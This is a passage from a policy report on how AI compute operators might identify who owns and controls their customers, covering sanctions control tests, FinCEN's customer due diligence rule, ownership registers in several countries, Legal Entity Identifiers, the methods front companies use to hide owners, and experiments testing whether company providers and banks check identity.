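The result is less clear if Tern does substantial work for other customers. The laboratory might only be Tern's largest client, and a builder follows a client's plans without coming under the client's control. A sanctions control test applies to a whole company, but the operator wants to know who directs one project.

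Evidence of control is also much harder to get than evidence of ownership. An ownership test needs a share register for every company in the chain, which may be private or false but is at least a standard document. Evidence of control is in emails, meetings, family relationships and side agreements. Even under an OFAC subpoena, GVA first produced about 173 documents, then about 1,300 more some two years later. A compute operator can question a customer and refuse to rent if the answers are poor, but it cannot compel anyone to hand over messages.

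The answer is also less certain. People can reasonably disagree about control even when they have the same evidence, and usually they won't have the same evidence. IPI's lawyers and OFAC reached opposite conclusions about the same account largely because OFAC knew about the meetings.

Mistakes harm different people in the two systems. An ownership test will clear some companies that a blocked person runs, which harms the public because the sanctions fail. A control test catches more of these companies, but a cautious firm will also turn away customers that no blocked person controls, or withhold money it owes them. Der Mond's defence shows that a debtor can also use a vague test as a reason not to pay.

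The law can soften this for the firm making the decision. EU sanctions regulations excuse anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. That seems fair when the test is vague. The UK has been harsher since June 2022, because its sanctions office can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge or suspicion. OFAC's strict liability was easier to defend when the 50 percent rule required only arithmetic, and this is probably the best argument for Davis Polk's position. In practice OFAC has stressed what the penalised parties knew or should have known, but a company can't count on OFAC continuing to do so.

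The trust cases do suggest one fairly easy check that requires no subpoena, which is to ask a compute operator's sales team who joined its calls about setting up the cluster. IPI's lawyers and screening software looked at documents, while the senior employee who had raised the money knew whose money it was. A compute operator could have the same gap, since its compliance staff see Tern's share register but its sales team may have spent weeks on calls with the laboratory's engineers.

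## The FinCEN customer due diligence rule

Under FinCEN's customer due diligence (CDD) rule, a company that opens an American bank account generally has to tell the bank which people own and run it. FinCEN published the rule in May 2016, and banks had to follow it from May 2018. The CDD rule has a bank start with a new customer and identify the people behind it, most of whom are not on any sanctions list, whereas a bank applying OFAC's 50 percent rule starts with sanctioned names and looks for the companies they own. Under the CDD rule, the bank mostly takes the customer's word for who its owners and managers are.

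### Who has to ask, and about whom

The rule covers federally regulated banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and commodity futures brokers, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) cites FinCEN's count of 14,554 institutions, including 8,988 banks.

Compute operators are not covered. The CDD rule does not require a cloud provider or data-centre company to find out who owns its customers. An operator meets the rule only as a bank's customer, when it may have to name its own owners. (In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule with a similar 25 percent test for cloud customers.)

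The rule covers customers that are corporations, limited liability companies, partnerships or their foreign equivalents, so it would cover Tern Data. It doesn't cover sole traders, because they deal with the bank directly and not through a separate company. It also leaves out many companies whose ownership a regulator or the public can already look up. The full text, in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, excludes regulated banks, state-regulated insurers, companies with securities registered in the United States, and American companies that are at least 51 percent owned by a company listed on a major US exchange, among others. A non-profit corporation has to name a manager but no owners.

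The rule exempts some accounts regardless of who the customer is, including those that finance the purchase or lease of equipment, if the bank pays the seller or lessor directly. The wording seems broad enough to include a loan for AI chips. The exemption does not apply if the customer can use the account to pay or receive payments from third parties, and the bank must identify the owners if a cash refund is possible. A bank lending tens of millions of dollars for chips would probably want to know who owned the borrower anyway, but this rule might not require it to ask.

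### The ownership prong and the control prong

The rule defines a beneficial owner in two ways, known as the ownership prong and the control prong. Under the ownership prong, the customer must name each individual who owns 25 percent or more of its equity, directly or indirectly, "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise". At most four people can each own that much, and there may be none. Under the control prong, the customer must name one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the customer, such as its chief executive or treasurer. The bank therefore gets between one and five names.

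"Control" is much narrower under this rule than in EU and UK sanctions law. FinCEN expects the customer to name one of its senior officials who knows its daily business. One name is enough, so a company whose chief executive defers to a powerful chairman can name the chief executive, and nobody has to work out which of them has the final say.

To answer honestly, Tern would name the property investor, who beneficially owns all of the company, and whoever manages it from day to day. The laboratory that directs the training run owns no shares and holds no office in Tern, so Tern has no reason under the rule to mention it.

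If a trust owns 25 percent or more of the customer, the rule treats the trustee as the beneficial owner of that stake, not the people who benefit from the trust. If there are several trustees, the bank has to identify only one. If the trustee is a company, such as a law firm, the bank does not have to identify any human being for that stake. If a company owned by Heritage Trust had opened an American bank account, this part of the rule would have required the bank to identify the trustee but not Kerimov, whose continuing interest OFAC later inferred from his conduct.

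### What the bank verifies

The person who opens the account gives the bank each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and identifying number, which for a foreigner can be a passport number. This person can be a non-owner, such as a finance manager, and certifies that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. FinCEN offers a standard form, but banks may use their own. The bank keeps the completed form and does not send it to FinCEN.

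The bank then has to verify identities. If Tern names Maria Lund as its only owner, the bank might look at a photocopy of her passport, contact her, or compare her details with another source. *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, from the credit union regulator NCUA, explains that the bank can do this within a reasonable time after the account is opened. If the bank verifies her identity properly, it will know that Maria Lund exists and have good reason to believe that the details are hers.

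A passport doesn't record who owns Tern, though, and FinCEN says a bank "need not independently investigate the legal entity customer's ownership structure". The bank may rely on what the customer's representative says unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. For example, a bank that had already received a share register naming someone else could not simply accept Lund as the owner.

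FinCEN does not allow customers to name nominees, but it makes the customer responsible for naming the real owner. If Tern falsely named a director of the corporate services firm as its owner, and the bank had no reason to doubt it, the bank could verify the director's identity from a passport and meet its obligations in full, even though its file would name the wrong owner.

A bank that reasonably suspects a customer of evading the rule should consider refusing or closing the account, or reporting the customer to FinCEN, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2018). A bank must also have a procedure for cases in which it cannot satisfy itself that it knows an owner's true identity.

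The customers who most need checking are the ones most likely to lie on the certification. It still has some value because it makes the customer commit to an answer, and the bank must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, so investigators can later find out who gave that answer. But the person who signed may have given a wrong answer in good faith, since the finance manager of a front company may never have met the real owner.

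The best argument for letting banks rely on what their customers tell them about ownership is the number of accounts involved. Gayed reports FinCEN's estimate that the covered institutions open about 5.46 million accounts for companies each year, based on an assumed 1.5 accounts per institution per working day, which FinCEN concedes may be too low. Tracing the shareholders behind every account would be enormously expensive, and most of the customers are presumably ordinary businesses. The argument is much weaker for an operator renting out thousands of AI chips at a time, because it has few customers of that size and each contract is worth enough to pay for some investigation.

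### After the account is open

The CDD rule also requires banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, watch for suspicious transactions, and update customer information when the risk warrants it. The duty to update arises when normal monitoring turns up something that bears on the customer's risk, such as a sign that the company has changed hands. There is no fixed schedule, and a routine review does not by itself oblige the bank to ask about ownership again. If the company has a new owner, the bank must get a new certification and do another identity check, though a phone call may be enough to update an address.

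FinCEN treats ownership as only one part of due diligence. Banks may set an ownership threshold below 25 percent for riskier customers, but FinCEN accepts that this will not always help, and that closer monitoring or information about expected account activity may reduce the risk more.

Monitoring can reveal things that a list of owners does not. If Tern had described itself to its bank as a small consultancy and then received $20 million from a foreign phone maker, the bank would have had good reason to ask what Tern was doing. But in the example, the phone maker pays the compute operator directly, so the money never passes through Tern's account. The operator sees the payment, but the CDD rule does not require it to ask any questions.

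### The rule in December 2026

The 2016 rule is still in force, with one significant relaxation. It originally required banks to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened an account, and loan renewals could count as new accounts. Under a FinCEN order of 13 February 2026, a bank has to do this only when a company opens its first account there, when the bank learns of facts that cast reasonable doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures call for it. Banks may still do it for every new account.

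The relaxation probably loses little, because a bank could already reuse an old form before the order if the customer confirmed, even orally, that it was still accurate. But the order does remove one occasion on which a company that had quietly changed hands would have had to disclose the change or lie about it.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed making this relief a permanent part of the rule. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue these taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Both changes carry out an executive order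 by President Trump. WilmerHale warns banks to be careful about asking the immigration questions, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine their reasons for doing so.

Gayed adds that under the proposal, banks could get ownership details from third parties, as long as the person opening the account still certifies them. The proposal is not yet law, and comments are due by 19 January 2027.

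Congress ordered a revision of the CDD rule in 2020 (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule*, 2026). A separate proposal of April 2026 would reorganise banks' anti-money-laundering programmes and make customer due diligence part of their internal controls. It would not require more kinds of business to have such a programme, according to Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026), so compute operators would still not need one. FinCEN permanently ended ownership reporting by US companies in August 2026, Newsroom America reported, so banks will have less to check a certification against.

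### One company under both rules

In an example from FinCEN's 2018 guidance, companies A and B each own half of a company called Customer. Allan owns 60 percent of A, and Betty owns the other 40 percent. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B.

FinCEN multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results, which OFAC does not do. Allan's share of Customer is 0.6 × 50 = 30 percent. Betty has 0.4 × 50 = 20 percent through A and a third of 50, or 16⅔ percent, through B, for a total of 36⅔ percent. Carl and Diane have 16⅔ percent each. The last column of the table applies OFAC's rule to the same company, assuming the person in that row is the only one under sanctions.

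| Person | Share of Customer | Named to the bank as an owner? | Customer blocked if this person is sanctioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Betty | 36⅔% | Yes | No |
| Carl | 16⅔% | No | No |
| Diane | 16⅔% | No | No |

The bank receives the names of Allan, Betty and one manager. Betty has the largest economic interest in Customer, but sanctions on her alone would not block Customer, because she holds only a minority of A and of B. Sanctions on Allan would block it, because he owns most of A, which owns half of Customer.

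Suppose Carl and Diane are both under sanctions. Together they own two thirds of B, so B is blocked, and Customer is blocked too because B owns half of it. Neither Carl nor Diane is on the bank's list, so the bank could follow the CDD rule fully, compare the three names it has with the sanctions list, find no match, and open an account for a blocked company.

A threshold of 10 percent would have caught Carl and Diane. It would still miss a sanctioned person at the top of a long chain of half-owned companies, because multiplying the stakes along the chain makes that person's share very small. The details that banks must collect on each owner do not include the size of the stake or the companies in between, so a bank needs the full ownership chart to work out whether OFAC's 50 percent rule applies.

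The two rules give different answers because they serve different purposes. OFAC's calculation gives a yes or no answer, and a yes means the bank must freeze the customer's property. The CDD rule produces a list of people, and no name on it automatically disqualifies the customer. FinCEN told banks in the Federal Register (2016) to use these names as they use other information about their customers. A bank can screen them against sanctions lists, consider them when judging the customer's risk, or give them to investigators who ask later.

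If five unrelated people each owned 20 percent of Customer, the list given to the bank would contain only the manager's name. Some companies really are owned that way, while in others the owners split their stakes to stay under the threshold.

The same thing can happen when one organisation owns the whole company. Suppose a privately held AI laboratory sets up a subsidiary to rent chips, and none of the laboratory's investors holds 25 percent. No individual meets the ownership prong for the subsidiary, so the only person it has to name is a manager. An operator that copied the CDD rule's list of required details would have a verified passport for that manager but might never see the laboratory's name, which it could have learned by asking which company owned the subsidiary.

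## Beneficial ownership registries

A beneficial ownership register is a government database of the individuals who own or control companies. In most countries the company itself supplies the information, so a compute operator that doubts a customer's account of its ownership and checks the register may only be comparing two statements from the same customer.

### From filing to search

The company works out who counts as an owner under the local rules, collects their details and sends them to the registrar. It must also report later changes. An entry typically gives each person's name, date of birth, nationality, address and type of interest, such as 25 to 50 percent of the shares.

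Registrars differ most in what they check. Some only reject incomplete forms, while others confirm that the named person exists. Few routinely ask for proof that this person really owns the company, which would mean reading share registers, trust deeds and private agreements, often from several countries. A false filing is usually a crime, but it can be punished only if someone notices it.

FATF tightened Recommendation 24, its standard on beneficial ownership, in March 2022. Countries must now have a public body hold ownership information, in a register or through an equally efficient alternative. The information must be accurate, by which FATF means that someone has verified the named person's identity and that this person really is the owner. The standard requires quick access for a country's own authorities but not for the public, so a country could comply fully without giving compute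 operators any ownership information to search.

### The United States

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. FinCEN's original rule, in force from January 2024, required most companies to report every individual who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. A wilfully false report could bring up to two years in prison. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, puts the number of companies covered at about 32.6 million.

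Two federal judges in Texas soon blocked the requirement nationwide. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes what followed. The Supreme Court suspended one order in January 2025, and the judge who had issued the other suspended it on 18 February. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against US citizens or US companies. An interim rule that month exempted every company formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

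A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*, 2025), and the Supreme Court later declined to hear two cases against it (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). But the law now applies to very few companies. Randall cites FinCEN's estimate that about 28,000 foreign companies still have to report. FinCEN also plans to delete about 15 million existing reports by February 2027.

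The Treasury's main argument was cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) estimates the labour cost of first reports at $21.7 billion in the first year, or roughly $670 per company, falling to $3.3 billion in later years. The act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if its reports would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" to investigators. The Treasury concluded that all American companies met both conditions. It stressed that the vast majority of small businesses are legitimate, which is surely true, but Congress wrote the law to find the few that are not.

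Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* describes a suit that twenty states and the District of Columbia filed on 27 October 2026. The states argue that an agency cannot exempt almost everyone Congress meant to cover. This argument looks serious, although the act puts no explicit limit on the size of an exempt class. The states have also asked the court to stop the deletion, which may already have begun. Until a court rules, American companies do not have to file beneficial ownership reports with FinCEN.

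Compute operators never had access to this database. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN publishes final rule on access to beneficial ownership information* (2024) lists six groups that could use it: federal agencies, state and local police with court authorization, certain foreign authorities, banks with the customer's consent, the banks' supervisors, and Treasury staff.

The remaining requirement is also easy to avoid. It covers companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state, and these companies report only their non-US owners. A foreign laboratory that set up a Delaware company to rent chips would have nothing to report, because the new company would be American. Delaware's own company register doesn't list shareholders either. Banks still collect ownership information under the CDD rule, but they keep it in their own files.

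### The United Kingdom

Anyone can search the UK's register for free on the website of Companies House, the company registrar. Since 2016 the register has listed each company's "people with significant control", or PSCs. A PSC holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family firm but still approves its major decisions.

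For indirect holdings, the UK requires a majority at each step, much as OFAC does. In FinCEN's example, Betty has a 36⅔ percent economic interest in a company through minority stakes in two others. If those two were unlisted foreign companies, her shares would not put her on the UK register.

If the shareholder is a UK company, the register usually names that company, and the searcher can then look it up. Companies House also publishes private companies' lists of shareholders. Both the register and these lists help an operator find an organisation.

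If Tern Data were a UK company, the "significant influence or control" test might cover the laboratory that directs its training run, or the people who control the laboratory. But government guidance on the test generally excludes anyone who deals with a company under an ordinary commercial contract, such as a customer or a lender. Tern could say that the laboratory was only a customer and file nothing about it.

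For years Companies House accepted almost anything that companies sent it. In 2023 Parliament gave it powers to question and reject filings, and mandatory identity checks began on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove who they are before taking up the post, and new people with significant control (PSCs) must do so within 14 days. Existing directors and PSCs had deadlines spread over the following year. At the end of June 2026 only 42 percent of PSCs had confirmed their identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements then due and 11.4 percent were on the way to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*).

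The punishments so far have been small. The Insolvency Service (2026) won its first convictions over these checks in September, against three directors. Two had not verified their identities, and the third had let one of them continue unverified. They were fined £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. Parliament has provided for prison sentences for deliberately false filings, but these fines would not worry anyone planning to rent tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

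The checks make it harder to register an invented person or use a stolen identity. Like a bank's passport check, they don't verify that the person really owns the company, which FATF's definition of accuracy also requires.

### Counting bad entries

In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness ran automated searches over the whole UK register, then about four million companies, for entries that looked wrong. Its report, *The Companies We Keep*, counted more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. It also found 328 companies in circular structures that seemed to control themselves, and five people who between them supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies. Some of these were no doubt typing errors. The searches could detect only implausible entries, so they would have missed an adult who lent their name to one company. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many plausible entries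 were false.

*Catch me if you can*, a 2023 study by Arun Advani and colleagues, compared a separate UK register for foreign companies that own land with official records of property held by foreign companies. For 71 percent of the properties held through overseas shell companies, essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public. Some companies had not registered, but much of the gap arose because the law at the time kept information about trusts private. A search of such a register can therefore fail to identify an owner even when the entries are accurate.

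Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports newer figures from the identity checks, including more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, 14,000 inaccurate PSC addresses, and more than 12 million verified appointments. The corrections equal about 0.6 percent of the appointments, but this isn't an error rate for ownership because it covers details such as misspelled names and wrong birth dates.

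A proper measurement would take a random sample of companies, trace who really owned each one, and compare the results with the register. That would be slow and expensive, and none of these counts used a method close to it. They still show that an operator should treat an entry as a claim by the company, which may be useful if it contradicts what the company has told the operator.

### The European Union

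A 2015 directive required EU countries to set up ownership registers. According to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), that directive gave access to the authorities and to businesses that must check their customers, such as banks and notaries. A 2018 directive opened the registers to everyone. On 22 November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down general public access. It held that letting anyone look up an owner seriously interfered with privacy and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Many national registers then cut off access, according to *Beneficial ownership* by FEBIS, a trade body for business information companies.

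A package of EU laws adopted in 2024 is meant to rebuild the system. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that each country must keep a central, machine-readable register and have ways to keep it accurate and up to date. Common rules on who counts as an owner will apply from July 2027. The threshold will be 25 percent or more, so four equal shareholders will all count. In the UK, none of them would count on shareholding alone.

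Anyone outside the authorities and regulated businesses now needs a "legitimate interest" to access beneficial ownership registers in the EU. The European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) defines this as an interest in preventing or combating money laundering, the crimes that generate the money, or terrorist financing. Journalists and campaign groups working on these subjects qualify, as does a business that is likely to enter into a transaction with a company and wants to keep the deal free of such crimes.

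A compute operator could apply for access under that last category if it feared Tern was paying with stolen money. It could probably also apply if it suspected a breach of EU sanctions, which the EU added to the list of underlying crimes in 2024. But curiosity alone about which laboratory was training a model would not be enough, and a suspected breach of American export controls probably wouldn't be either.

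Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer such requests within 12 working days, according to the *EU UBO register access 6AMLD guide 2026* by Kyckr, a company that sells ownership data. That is quick enough for a large chip contract, which takes weeks to negotiate. But many countries aren't ready. In September the European Commission sent formal notices over the access rules to 18 of the 27 member states, according to Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026).

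For now, who can search a register depends on the country. Czechia closed its public register in December 2025. In Estonia, anyone could still search by company or by person in November 2026, so an operator could discover that two apparently unrelated businesses had the same owner (Teige 2026, *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*). Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* found that only France and Spain gave general access to anyone who had proved a legitimate interest, while most countries required a new application for each case.

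### Singapore

Much of the AI computing power that companies rent in Asia is in Singapore or belongs to companies registered there. Singaporean companies have had to keep a register of their controllers since 2017 and file it with the government's company registrar, ACRA, since 2020. A controller has more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or significant control by other means. A controller can be a company or an individual, so a parent laboratory can appear in a filing. In 2025 Singapore raised the maximum fine for breaking these rules to S$25,000.

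Only government agencies can search Singapore's register of company controllers. Anyone can buy a company's profile from ACRA, the country's company regulator, for a few dollars, but the profile lists only directors and legal owners (the registered shareholders), who may not be the people who control the company. Reporters have used such filings to investigate Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips.

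### Parent companies and the Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that uniquely identifies a company or other organisation worldwide. Financial regulators created the system after struggling during the 2008 crisis to work out which companies in a failing banking group owed money to whom. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a non-profit in Switzerland, runs the system, and anyone can search the records for free.

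Each record gives a company's official name, address and registration number. It should also name the company's direct parent and ultimate parent. In accounting terms, a parent is a company that includes another company's results in its own consolidated accounts, which present a whole group as a single business. The ultimate parent is the highest company that does so. The organisation that issues the code checks the claimed parents against accounts or other documents where it can.

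An accounting parent is always an organisation, so it is never a beneficial owner. An LEI record can name a laboratory as the ultimate parent of its subsidiaries even if no investor holds enough of the laboratory to count as a beneficial owner.

One company can control another for accounting purposes without owning shares in it. Under international accounting rules, the laboratory might have to consolidate Tern if it directed Tern's main activity and took most of the gains and losses from that activity. This problem has long arisen with companies set up to keep debts or projects off another company's books.

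Coverage is the main weakness of the legal entity identifier (LEI) system. A few million organisations have LEIs, mostly because they trade securities or derivatives, and a small company formed to rent chips has no general duty to get one. A company with an LEI can also give a reason instead of naming a parent, such as that its owners are individuals or that the information is not public. Records must be renewed every year, and many are out of date.

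The table compares what honest filings would reveal about Tern and about a subsidiary wholly owned by an AI laboratory. It assumes that no individual owns 25 percent of the laboratory or otherwise controls it, and that the laboratory is not a UK company.

| Record | Can an operator search it in December 2026? | Tern Data | Laboratory's subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's database | No | Nothing, if formed in the US | Nothing, if formed in the US |
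| UK company register | Yes, free | Services firm as shareholder, investor as PSC | Laboratory as shareholder |
| EU ownership registers | In some countries, or with a legitimate interest | Property investor | Senior managers |
| Singapore company register | Shareholders yes, controllers no | Services firm | Laboratory |
| LEI record | Yes, if the customer has one | Usually no parent | Laboratory |

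The operator learns who is behind the subsidiary from ordinary shareholder lists and accounting data, not from beneficial ownership registers. Only an LEI record could link Tern to the laboratory, and only if the laboratory consolidated Tern in its accounts.

### Privacy and the case for access

Strangers can use a public register to learn who is rich and to find details that could help them steal an identity or choose someone to extort. Most of the people listed have done nothing wrong. In a Latvian case decided in September 2026, 17 minority shareholders objected to a law that put shareholders' names, identity numbers and contact details online, where unidentified users could download them in bulk. The Court of Justice of the European Union found such unconditional publication incompatible with data protection law (*EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all*,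 2026). The court has accepted access for people with a legitimate interest (eucrim, *ECJ*).

Campaigners answer that outsiders find things that officials miss. Transparency International EU says that in 2018 its Czech counterpart used Slovakia's public register to connect the Czech prime minister with a large agricultural company. It also cites a World Bank finding that 70 percent of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. That finding shows how useful anonymity is to corrupt officials, but it doesn't show how many of them a public register would have stopped. In Luxembourg, more companies closed than opened in 2020, the year after the register began. Perhaps some owners closed their companies to avoid being named, though 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic.

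Public access also helps people find errors. Global Witness could count the infants listed as owners only because it could download the whole UK register, but bulk downloading by strangers is one of the things the Latvian shareholders feared. Allowing access only by individual request protects owners better but makes an independent audit of the register much harder. Giving vetted researchers the full data would be a reasonable compromise.

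The privacy objection is much weaker for ownership links between companies, which are mostly what a compute operator needs to know. EU data protection law covers individuals, not companies, and few people would be at risk if a register revealed that one company owned another. Governments could publish every company in an ownership chain and restrict access to information about the people at the top. Anti-corruption campaigners would dislike this because they want those people's names, but an operator could then trace a subsidiary to its parent laboratory without seeing investors' personal information.

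## How front companies and nominees hide owners

People can hide behind a company by concealing facts, for example by putting a stand-in on the share register. They can also legitimately stay below an ownership threshold, for example by holding 49 percent when the rule applies at 50. More careful checking can uncover the real owner behind a stand-in, but it doesn't help against a genuine 49 percent stake because the register is already accurate.

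### Methods, tests and traces

FATF, the Egmont Group and OFAC publish typologies, which are catalogues of how offenders operated in known cases. The same few methods recur in them, and none works against every test.

| Method | What it can defeat | Trace it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stake just under a threshold | The 50 percent rule or a 25 percent test, but not necessarily a control test | A split such as 49–51, or a small sale around the date of sanctions |
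| Nominee shareholder | Share registers, and percentage tests that rely on them | The same name or address behind many unrelated companies |
| Nominee director | Checks on a company's named managers | A director of dozens of companies who can't explain this one's business |
| Transfer to a relative or employee | Both percentage tests | A low price, or a former owner who still gives instructions |
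| Trust | Both percentage tests, and many registers | A trustee who consults someone with no formal role |
| Chain through several countries | Registers, and 25 percent tests that multiply stakes | Layers with no commercial purpose |
| Control by contract, debt or option | Both percentage tests, and share registers | One client or lender with unusual power over the company |

A stake that a blocked person holds through a nominee still counts towards the 50 percent, but an operator that relies on the share register will miss it. A professional nominee at least has a contract and a client file that investigators can demand. The 2018 FATF–Egmont Group study raised more concern about informal nominees, such as spouses, children and business associates, who may have nothing in writing.

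FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes a French case in which a control test caught a suspected link that a test of shareholdings alone would have missed. Two French companies bought foreign electronic components and resold them to an intermediary in the Middle East or North Africa, which supplied a Russian company under US sanctions. The Russian company had sold its shares in one of the French companies to a foreign investor, and the scheme also involved a transfer of ownership to the wife of the man behind both French companies. OFAC had sanctioned him and the two companies, but the EU had not. The French authorities used the EU's control criteria to freeze €1 million because they suspected that the Russian company still controlled the French company whose shares it had sold.

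Discretionary trusts cause a different problem for percentage tests. The trustee decides which beneficiaries receive money and how much, so no beneficiary has a fixed share to compare with 25 or 50 percent. In its trust cases, OFAC looked instead at who actually made the decisions. FATF tightened its standard on trusts in 2023 and then published *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) to help governments and businesses apply the new requirements.

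Owners can hide behind a chain of companies in several countries because each country's register usually covers only its own companies. Someone tracing a Delaware company to a parent in a second country and a foundation in a third needs records from all three, and one closed register is enough to stop the search. OFAC's rule can handle a long chain, but only if the operator has the records for every link. FATF notes that offenders also use complicated structures to slow investigators down. Delay could be enough for a training run, since a three-month rental would be over before investigators finished tracing a chain that takes six months.

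Someone can control a company through a contract, debt or option without owning any shares in it. Tern Data already follows the laboratory's instructions under an agreement. If the laboratory had also lent Tern money and could demand repayment at any time, Tern would have a strong reason to obey. An option is a right to buy something later at an agreed price. If the laboratory had an option to buy Tern for one dollar, it could take over the company whenever it liked, but the share register would not name the laboratory until it did. An EU or UK control test might well catch all three arrangements if the operator could see the agreements.

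### An experiment with company sellers

Most people who want a company in another country buy it from a corporate service provider, a firm that files the paperwork and often supplies an address and directors. If the provider never learns who its customer is, the police can't get the name from it later. *Global Shell Games* describes a test of how often providers ask who their customers are. In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company, lower taxes and confidentiality.

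Each provider received a randomly chosen version of the email, so differences in the replies could be attributed to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second, the consultant worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. A third was meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing, with a consultant who was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions quoted FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

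Proper identification meant a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. In 48 percent of replies, the provider offered a company without requiring such a copy, including 22 percent in which it required no identification at all. In about half of the remaining replies, the provider asked for a certified copy, and in the others it turned the customer away.

The researchers also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to find one that asked for no identification, which they called the Dodgy Shopping Count. It was 7.8 in the rich countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens, so finding an untraceable company meant approaching about three times as many providers in a tax haven as in a rich country. In a separate American sample, 41.5 percent of the providers that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5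 percent in the international sample.

Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries could enforce the rules but are unwilling to, since poorer countries enforce them better. That seems right, though tax havens had also been under heavy outside pressure to reform. A Delaware company therefore deserves at least as many questions from a compute operator as one from the Cayman Islands. No Cayman provider in the experiment offered a company without identification.

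The corruption email hardly changed the Dodgy Shopping Count in the international sample (11.3, against 11.5 for the baseline), but the terrorism email raised it to 18.5. Quoting FATF's rule made no real difference, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the problem. When the email offered extra money, the share of providers asking for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent.

About six in ten emails got no answer. To test whether the silent providers were avoiding a suspicious customer, the researchers sent them a harmless note asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored it, which suggests that most had not been silent out of caution. A more serious limitation is that the researchers never bought a company, and some providers that asked for no identification by email might have required a passport before completing the sale.

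A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails that led to an offer requiring no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while the share that led to a demand for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. They treat the comparison as tentative because the two rounds used different lists of providers. They also compared the first round's results with a database of countries' financial secrecy laws. Providers in places with stricter laws behaved better, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between places.

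### The same experiment on banks

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, so the researchers approached banks next. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes how this time they set up 12 real companies in places that signalled different risks, including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea, Pakistan and New Zealand. They then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, giving annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

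*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike, except that they more often refused or did not answer companies that showed signs of terrorist financing. Higher revenue did not make the banks more willing to take a company on. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's passport would have been enough. The paper suggests that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing risk against reward for each customer.

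The experiment measured replies to emails, and a bank might check more carefully before opening an account. Still, a compute operator shouldn't assume that a customer with a company registration and a bank account has been through two serious ownership checks.

### What investigators found in real cases

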